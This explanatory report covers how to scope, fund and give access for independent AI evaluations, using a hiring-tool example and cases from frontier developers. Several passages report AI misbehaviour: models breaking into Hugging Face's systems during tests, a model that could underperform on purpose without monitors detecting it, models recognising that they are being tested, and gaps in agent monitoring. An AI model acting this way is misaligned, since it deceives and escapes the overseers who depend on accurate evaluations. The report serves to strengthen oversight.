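The description of the evidence needed to reach a conclusion should state what result would count as a failure. There is often no agreed standard, but Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set one. The evaluator can name failures that are unacceptable however well the tool does otherwise, such as showing one applicant another's medical details. A single case then requires somebody to fix the problem and test again. For everything else, the evaluator can compare the tool with its previous version, with similar products, or with people doing the same work. The comparison with people is especially relevant to Employer B. If its recruiters had a ratio of 0.5 before using any software, the tool would still fall below the threshold, but dropping it might make things worse.

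Evaluation plans always change somewhat during testing. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators have to try a prompt, see how the model fails and adjust. NAAIMES accepts this, provided that they document every round of changes, why they made each change and how it affected the results. METR handled a bigger change in a similar way when it added tasks to the test suite it uses to estimate how long a task AI agents can complete, and moved the suite to new software. According to OpenAI, METR reported the change and evaluated models again under the new set-up, so that readers would not mistake a new measuring method for a more capable model.

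In the hiring case, suppose the vendor installs version 4.3 halfway through the evaluation. The evaluator should log the date, keep the two versions' results separate, and note whether enough time remains to reach a conclusion on either. If the employer then asks to drop the warehouse jobs because "the data are messy", the evaluator should also log that request and the reason for it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate oversight body review changes to the scope, budget or decision criteria when those changes follow from a request for more information.

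Kalkar and colleagues also want reports to distinguish the results of planned tests from what evaluators found by exploring further. The reason is partly statistical. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike, and an evaluator checks it for 20 different groups, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An evaluator who reports only the group that raised the alarm, as if it had been the subject all along, will mislead readers even if every number is correct. Trying several boundaries and reporting only the one with the best ratio misleads readers in the same way, but in the vendor's favour.

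An exploratory finding can still be the most important one in the report. If the evaluator comes across a group that the tool almost never selects, they should tell the employer at once, and the employer may want to stop using the tool while someone checks. The label "exploratory" means only that the finding came from a search, and that a planned test on new data would make it more certain.

### When time and money are short

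UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice published by INESIA, the French national institute for evaluating AI, for evaluators who cannot test everything. INESIA advises them to begin by working out what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should start with light tests to see whether there are signs of a problem worth examining in depth, and report the limitations clearly.

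For example, the evaluator can leave out the tool's speed if the employer will renew its licence whatever the evaluator finds about it. The impact ratio suits a quick first test, since the employer already has the records and the calculation might take a day. A ratio of 0.6 would justify a longer investigation into which parts of an application lower women's scores.

But the light test also needs the right boundary. An evaluator who began with the pooled data from Employers A and B would get 0.96, see no sign of trouble and stop. A quick check at each employer takes only slightly longer.

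A light test is more informative when it finds a problem than when it finds nothing. A model that completes a simulated attack on a small budget is clearly capable of it, but the British institute's figures suggest that a model that fails might succeed with ten times the budget. A quick negative result is therefore a weak reason to stop testing, particularly for dangerous capabilities. NAAIMES considers it an open question whether running an evaluation with less computing power counts as good practice.

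Researchers at the European Commission (2026) treat the choice as a trade-off between how much an evaluation reveals about a risk and how much time, data, computing power or sensitive access it requires. Each type of evaluation has less and more demanding versions, for instance with fewer or more samples. Evaluators can therefore apply INESIA's advice by asking at each step whether the next, more demanding version could still change the decision.

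Cost can also change the question without anyone noticing. Automatic grading is cheap, so evaluators who need to save money tend to choose things that software can score. NAAIMES warns that they may end up measuring a convenient substitute for what they wanted to know. Software can easily check whether a hiring tool extracts the right dates from a CV, but checking whether the tool undervalues experience gained abroad is harder and would probably require people who know the job to read applications. If the budget doesn't cover that, the evaluator should list the question among the exclusions, where the employer can see it.

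### How scopes fail

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm while the developer's staff are using it, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

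Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to examine the training run as well, including intermediate versions of the model, the signals that rewarded it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to offer such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the Hugging Face case supports its view. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators inside a company examine at least its monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally, the security controls and permissions for those agents, and the alignment of its models. A report probably has this gap if it names one version, tested just before release, and doesn't cover the company's own use of the model. The gap matters less for the employer, whose applicants encounter only the finished product.

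Testing a model without its tools is a different mistake, and it usually makes the model look weaker. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better in long simulated attacks when the harness condensed earlier steps so that the model kept the relevant information. Attackers can build such software too. The British institute's experts broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards using a harness, written with Codex, that applied their method at every turn of the conversation. OpenAI suggests that if they had only typed in requests one by one, the results might have supported only a narrower claim about simpler attacks. Testing a model without its filters, on the other hand, may make it look more dangerous than the product people use. A report that gives a model's name and score but not its tools, settings, safeguards and budget is a sign of either mistake.

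People also apply results in places where nobody has tested the tool. Kalkar and colleagues say a finding should not transfer automatically to another workplace, workflow, country, group of users or consequential use, and that a new version of a model should prompt a fresh review. Employer A's ratio of 1.0 is accurate, and a salesperson could quote it to Employer B in good faith. To notice the problem, Employer B would have to compare the people and jobs in the scope with its own. A good record at a very similar employer might justify a smaller test, but Employer B would still need to test the tool.

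The remaining failure is wording a conclusion more broadly than the evidence supports, as when "Version 4.2 selected men and women at equal rates at Employer A last year" becomes "the product is free of bias". Kalkar and colleagues recommend attaching findings only to a defined service or decision process, never to a developer, a family of models or a brand. Readers can check whether the conclusion states the version, place and period. If these appear only in an appendix, the conclusion is probably too broad. The same problem occurs in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, when "the evaluators could not get the model to do it" becomes "the model cannot do it" and then "the model is safe".

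### Leaving room for the unexpected

Even with a careful scope, evaluators mostly find what they planned to look for. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be manageable for human misuse, because experts can try to anticipate what criminals would think of. They are much less confident about AI systems that act on their own, which may cause harm in ways that no person has considered.

The usual remedy is to reserve part of the time for open-ended inquiry. OpenAI says it scopes its work with independent laboratories this way, and that outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim or assessment about a particular capability. The teams choose how to test, but the scope still limits them to that capability, so they could miss a risk in another area.

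An evaluator who wants more freedom than that should have it written into the plan. For instance, the plan might reserve two of ten testing days for questions the evaluator chooses along the way, with the same access as for the planned tests and the right to report any findings. Otherwise, the open-ended testing is likely to be cut first when the planned tests overrun.

Two unscheduled days give the evaluator a chance to follow up something odd. In the hiring case, a tester might notice that several strong applicants with low scores had all taken time off work to look after a relative. Carers were not in the scope, but the tester could submit a few dozen pairs of applications that differ only in that gap, report the result as exploratory, and suggest that the next plan include carers from the start. The extra days will not prove that a tool has no hidden faults, and a commissioner should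 not pay for them in the hope that they will.

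## Choosing and paying the evaluator

Suppose the employer in the hiring case has written the scope and now needs someone to carry out the evaluation. The vendor recommends a firm that has evaluated the product for other customers and offers to pay half the fee. The firm knows the product and could start next week. It also knows that the vendor can send it more customers and would probably stop doing so after a bad report.

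*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and communicate the results, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and access. An evaluator may be free of one kind of influence but badly exposed to another.

### The parts of independence

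| Part | Test a reader can apply | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Would a bad finding cost the evaluator income, now or later? Does it sell the company anything else? | A fee that does not depend on the findings, and a ban on selling advice to the evaluated company |
| Choice of evaluator | Who picked the evaluator, and could they have gone elsewhere for a better result? | Someone else assigns the evaluator, or evaluators rotate |
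| Shareholdings | Do the evaluator, its staff, their households or its funders own part of the company or a competitor? | A ban for the organisation and recusal for individuals, who then take no part |
| Career and social ties | Has anyone on the team recently worked for the company, discussed a job there, or lived with someone who works there? | Disclosure of past ties, recusal for current ones |
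| Future access | Can the company withdraw something that the evaluator needs for its next project? | Access guaranteed for a fixed period, and money to buy computing power elsewhere |
| Prior commitment to a conclusion | Did the evaluator write down beforehand which results would count for and against its view? | A plan recorded before testing, and a second evaluator with a different outlook |

Disclosure is the weakest of these safeguards because it warns readers of a conflict but leaves them to guess how far it affected the findings. Recusal works when one person owns shares in the company, but it is little help when the whole organisation depends on that company. The only remedies then are to end the tie or choose another evaluator.

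A fixed fee removes only part of an evaluator's financial conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. An auditor in that position could lose far more than the audit fee by reporting what it finds. This is the reason to ban evaluators from selling advice to a company they are evaluating, even advice unrelated to the evaluation.

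Shares are harder to deal with in AI than the simple rule suggests, because many people who can assess a frontier model used to work for a developer and, as Koivula and Tlaie note, usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. Shares in a competitor matter too, although they would push the evaluator towards harshness. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an outside assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over the firm, or whether it still owns the stake. Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, an evaluator would only have to disclose such a stake. American heart specialists use a stricter rule for treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's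 maker may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman's most telling criticism of AEF-1 is that its checklist question about employment covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors, which leaves out people who have just left or are about to join. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer to the checklist question was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have been open about the talks, but a reader who saw only the checklist would not have known about them.

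A job offer under discussion is a more serious conflict than a past job because the company can still withdraw it, so recusal seems right in that case. Barring everyone who worked for a developer in the past four years would remove much of the field's expertise, so disclosure may be the better rule for past jobs, perhaps with people recused from judging their own work.

Social ties are harder to count. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that accountancy rules would probably require METR to withdraw, since accountants generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. The comparison is fair, but accountancy has many more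 qualified replacements than AI evaluation does.

Evaluators who depend on a company for future access can be influenced without anyone threatening them. Adan and colleagues draw on research by Whittaker, who found that people who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose access. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, local teams that designed an evaluation but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. A conflict checklist is poorly suited to this problem because it cannot record future invitations that the company has not yet decided whether to make.

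An evaluator's prior commitments can bias how it interprets results. METR describes its mission as helping the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and an evaluator with that mission might read an unclear result as a warning, while a consultancy that sells AI projects might find it reassuring. Excluding everyone with opinions about AI would leave mostly people who have not thought about it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to admit several organisations with different viewpoints and to let them explain where their conclusions differ.

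### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on paying evaluators comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to have yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different system. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the treatment group, the researchers changed several things together:

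- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate set in advance.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and took the same measurements again. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Incompetence can't explain much of the difference, because auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the treatment group.

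Plants in the treatment group then also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. The effect is modest, but the researchers had changed only the audits, not the pollution limits or the penalties.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' terms of employment can change their findings, but there are several reasons not to apply its numbers to AI. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much central payment would have achieved without the back-checks. The old system was also unusually corrupt, which left more room for improvement. An evaluator with a scientific reputation to protect may distort its findings much less than the Gujarat auditors did.

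The larger difference is in measurement. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. An evaluator's conclusion that the risk of a model working against its developer is "low" is a judgement, and checking it would produce another judgement. Paying for accuracy would then mean paying evaluators to agree with whoever checks them. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants for what the auditors found, and enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas frontier AI has few evaluators and, in most places, no such regulator.

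Audits of hiring tools are closer to the Gujarat case. Two people with the same application records and the same scope should calculate the same impact ratio, and many statisticians can do this. The Gujarat experiment therefore probably applies better to the employer than to the large developers, although most of the current debate about paying evaluators is about the developers.

### Shopping for a rating

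A related problem arose on a much larger scale before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid government-recognised credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency went to another that would give it. Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

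Shopping around can produce this result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three firms each have a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe tool, and their mistakes are independent. A company that must accept the first firm's verdict gets a false pass 20 per cent of the time. If it can try all three firms until one passes the tool, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Customers see one favourable report from a reputable firm, with no errors they could detect. In practice the stricter firms would also lose business, so the remaining firms would become more lenient over time.

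The ratings are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned agencies to banks at random. Agencies also made mistakes about house prices that they might have made regardless of who paid them. Still, the case suggests that official recognition of evaluators offers little protection while the evaluated company can choose among them. Anyone who receives a favourable AI evaluation can ask the vendor for a list of every evaluation it commissioned in the past two years, including those it stopped or did not publish. A refusal is a reason for caution, though not proof of a problem.

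### Donations, fees and a model's own review

METR pays for its work mostly with donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. METR therefore loses no fee if it publishes an unfavorable report on a developer, which removes the most obvious pressure on a paid evaluator.

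However, METR does accept "significant free tokens" (free use of models) from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls the money from a philanthropic grant but only partly controls credits from a provider. If a developer withdrew its credits, METR would need to raise more money or do less work, and it could not buy access to an unreleased model. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

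Apollo Research takes the opposite view on fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally asks its clients to pay the market rate. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. These rules let an evaluator grow with demand and make it difficult to disguise a favour as a grant. One pressure remains, because a developer can pay the agreed fee for an unfavourable report and still give the next contract to someone else.

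Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though the company acknowledges that pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet, would be better.

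Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) described a joint business group, training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a product the two companies would sell together. It called the arrangement its largest deployment of Claude Code, its programming tool. Accenture therefore earns money by helping customers use Claude, and a report that frightened those customers could hurt Accenture's sales.

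Under the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on the same day as the Accenture announcement, evaluators inside a developer should have no other significant commercial business with it. Accenture does not meet that condition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets somewhat looser criteria, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size may not depend on any single client, but the people who run its Claude practice might depend on Anthropic. Judging the arrangement would require knowing whether Faculty's evaluators answer to anyone whose bonus rises with sales of Claude.

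Unlike a small nonprofit, Accenture can hire quickly and has staff who have seen how businesses use AI in practice. Anthropic has also given METR employee-like access and works with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, so Accenture is not its only check. If the evaluators separately examine some of the same questions, readers can compare the findings of an evaluator that sells Claude services with those of one that takes no fee.

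Anthropic has also used its own model as a reviewer. For its August 2026 risk report, it gave a version of Claude called Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the result. The review took 24 minutes. It acknowledged that a Claude model was assessing Claude models, and called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms:

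- One section was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published an abstract version.

Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it did not delay the report to do so.

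A review by a company's own model is fast, and it avoids showing confidential material to outsiders. Claude's review also produced specific complaints that an outside evaluator could follow up, starting with the redacted incident. But Anthropic trained Claude, chose it as the reviewer, set its task and controlled what it could read, so the review counts as internal evaluation, however critical it is. If Claude had a hidden tendency to mislead, its own review would be a poor way to discover it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the report, but The Next Web noted that it had not.

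### Companies pay, someone else chooses

With a pooled fund, companies would still pay for evaluations but would no longer choose the evaluator. In Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a law would require companies to pay fees in advance, scaled to their size and the complexity of the evaluation. An administrator would hold the money, and neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund. A separate body would decide which evaluators qualify.

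For each evaluation, qualified evaluators would submit a plan and a price. The administrator's allocation committee would first check their expertise, security and staffing, then compare prices only among those that passed. If several were suitable, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. The company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

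The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it delivered the final assessment. Payment would depend on whether qualified people had followed the agreed plan and justified any changes. Evaluators would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since either would distort the findings. Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This reserve is the nearest equivalent to the Gujarat back-checks, but those were random, while most repeat evaluations would be triggered by a documented concern.

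Kalkar and colleagues take parts of this design from existing institutions. Public companies in the United States must pay fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, shows how a voluntary fund can fall short. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. These examples show that companies can pay for oversight through an intermediary, but not that this makes the oversight more accurate. The main evidence for that is still the Gujarat experiment.

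Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that could start without a law. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and anyone working with a single company would rotate out after a set period. This version could begin sooner, but a company that disliked its assessors could stop contributing.

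Cost seems the least serious objection for large developers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a contribution of 0.05 per cent of capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, four times the top of that range, although it covers building a new field as well as paying for evaluations. But even a low fee could be too much for a small hiring-software vendor if the fund needs an elaborate committee to assign a two-week audit.

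Delay is a better objection. Bids, conflict checks and appeals take time, and developers release new models every few months. An administrator could appoint evaluators to a developer for a fixed term, say two years, which would avoid a competition before each release and give the evaluators time to learn how the company works. But they would also become friends with its staff and hear about job openings there, which could make them less independent. Rotating evaluators limits this problem but loses some of what they have learned.

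The shortage of experts is the hardest problem for a fund to solve. If only two teams can test a model for a particular biological danger and one of them advises the developer, the administrator has no real choice. Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the list further. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and new entrants, and would let specialists work as subcontractors under one accountable evaluator. That will take years, and until then an administrator may have to accept an evaluator with a known conflict, disclose it, and pay a second team to check the parts of the work where the conflict matters most.

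Pooled funding could start sooner for tools such as hiring software, where there are more suitable evaluators and the results are easier to check. The employer in the example can apply the same idea before a fund exists. It can turn down the vendor's half of the fee, find three qualified firms that do no other business with the vendor, and pick one at random. It can also fix the fee in advance, keep the manager who bought the software out of the decision, and set aside a small sum for a second firm to recheck a random sample of the applications.

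## What the evaluator may see, and for how long

The firm that the employer picked to evaluate its hiring tool now needs access to the tool, and the vendor offers a login for five days. The firm can use it to submit made-up applications and read the scores, but it can't find out what the vendor trained the tool on. This access will limit what the firm can conclude, however honest and competent it is.

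*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time, which people often lump together. An evaluator may get plenty of one and very little of another.

### Access to the model

An evaluator with no special access tests the same product that customers get, which is enough to check some of the developer's claims. If the developer says its product ignores an applicant's sex, the evaluator can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. But the product's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for a sound statistical conclusion. If the product is already on sale, the findings also come too late to influence its release.

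Some developers let evaluators test a version without safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that does not refuse requests. This keeps evaluators from mistaking a refusal for an inability. A model that refuses 100 questions about pathogens scores zero whether or not it knows the answers. If it does know them, somebody could later get them by finding a way past the refusals or stealing the model. Testing the model with and without safeguards also shows how much of the protection comes from the safeguards. METR and SecureBio have tested such versions, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

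Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read this reasoning has a better chance of telling whether a model failed a task because it was unable to do it, misunderstood it or held back on purpose. METR found that automated monitors caught 80 per cent of misbehaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning, and 52 per cent when they could not. Human evaluators probably benefit too, though perhaps less with newer models. OpenAI reported that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes. Astra could also do badly in tests on purpose when told to, without specialised monitors detecting it. Innocent-looking reasoning from such a model is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

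"Grey-box" access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 500 times has a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never seeing that answer, and might conclude that the model doesn't give it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities could see the 0.1 per cent after a single query. In a product with millions of users, even an answer this rare could reach many people. The method works less well for long answers, because there are too many possible answers to check.

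With "white-box" access, the evaluator can examine the whole model and retrain it. Retraining can bring out an ability that ordinary questions don't reveal, so an evaluator with this access is less likely to mistake a dormant ability for an absent one. This access matters most when outsiders could retrain the model themselves, as they can with models that anyone may download.

### Documents, staff and live systems

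An evaluator with full access to a model still learns little about how the developer trained, tested and guards it. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

Internal documents can show how close a public statement comes to being wrong. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The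 public statement was consistent with that figure, but most readers would probably have assumed a wider margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A developer that chooses which documents to share can still leave out an important one. Employees can help evaluators find it because they know what exists. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". When METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they asked OpenAI's staff how the company had compiled the data they were analysing, and then requested more complete records. Without those conversations, they might have mistaken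 a gap in the records for a gap in the agents' activity. Employees may also tell evaluators about worries they haven't raised with their managers.

Evaluators with access to a company's live systems can test whether its procedures work in practice. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The tester found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about and discovered that some agent activity went unmonitored. METR called one of the flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A developer could build a copy of these systems for outsiders to test remotely, but the copy might differ from the original or soon become outdated.

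Live access also helps evaluators put a developer's statistics in context. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of one category of activity, but the monitoring did not cover the cybersecurity tests from which models broke into Hugging Face's systems. An evaluator who knew only the percentage could have concluded that the monitoring missed almost nothing.

### Access levels and assurance levels

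The European Union's code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define that term. In its AEF-1 standard, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for "sufficient technical access", which is not much more specific. To make such phrases easier to apply, Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels in January 2026 and matched each to a phrase in the code.

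| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries and answers, sometimes with the reasoning text | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: full internals and retraining | Comprehensive | "more innovative" processes | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

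The matching is the researchers' own reading of the code, and they expect the standards to change. Oddly, it makes "best practice" the lowest level, so a developer could give outsiders little more access than its customers get and still call it "best practice". The levels also combine model access with information, so they don't fit an evaluator who may inspect every number in the model but gets no documents. Still, readers of a safety report would learn much more from "AL1 for four days" than from "we worked with external experts".

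Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much readers can rely on the conclusions. At the lower of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-1 matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

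The numbers on the two scales do not correspond. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model could examine its internals for a month and still be unable to say whether the company monitors its agents properly. Determining that would require records, interviews and live systems, which relate more to the assurance level. It would help if reports gave both levels.

Brundage and colleagues base what an evaluator can conclude on the access it has, an approach that also works for smaller evaluations. With a five-day login, the hiring firm could report that version 4.2 gave equal scores to most of its paired applications. To report that the vendor had removed biased decisions from the training data, the firm would need to see the data or a reliable record of it. If the vendor refuses, the firm can still publish the first finding but should leave out the second claim.

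### What short windows cost

Charnock and colleagues describe evaluation periods that range from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. In the same month, its chief executive promised to let evaluators work inside the company, so a developer can offer one evaluator extensive access while refusing another.

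Evaluators use extra time to design tests for the particular model, fix faulty software and repeat surprising results. Without it, they may miss a dangerous ability because their software didn't work well with the new model, or report one that a second run would have shown to be a scoring error. If they find a fault in the safeguards, they also need time to test the developer's fix, which the British institute had no chance to do with GPT-5.5.

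The investigation at OpenAI shows how hard it is to predict how long an evaluation will take. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. They estimated that about a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They also could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and more days on site would not by themselves have given them that access.

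These are individual cases, and nobody repeated an evaluation with a longer window. They are a reason to avoid fixed limits of a few days, but they do not show that 20 days is the right number. Long evaluations also burden developers, who must assign staff to help and may have to delay a release.

Evaluators can gain time by starting before the model is finished. OpenAI, for example, gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5. Since further training can change a model's behaviour, evaluators would still need a few days with the final version to repeat their most important tests. The hiring firm's vendor may update the product during the evaluation, so the firm could ask it to keep a copy of version 4.2 running for a month or two. This would also let another firm repeat the work later.

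### Evaluators inside the developer

Embedded assessments give outsiders much the same kind of access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its own employees have. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have inspectors on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, sets out seven questions that developers and evaluators need to settle before the work begins.

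| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, the alignment of models | At least all three |
| How may they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
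| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Which terms apply? | Rights of access, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
| What becomes public? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
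| Who hears of serious concerns? | No one formally, a senior employee, an oversight body, or the government | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

The recommendations assume that the developer will grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. This default matters because evaluators can't list everything they will need beforehand. If they must justify each document in advance, they will mostly see documents they already suspected were relevant.

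Continuous assessment is the most demanding recommendation. The reason for it is that developers constantly change their monitoring, so a finding from a three-week visit may soon be out of date. Where continuous assessment isn't feasible yet, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts regular visits of flexible length as an interim solution, with follow-ups after certain events.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage that SE Gyges quotes. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise. Both companies also had a looser commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge by companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

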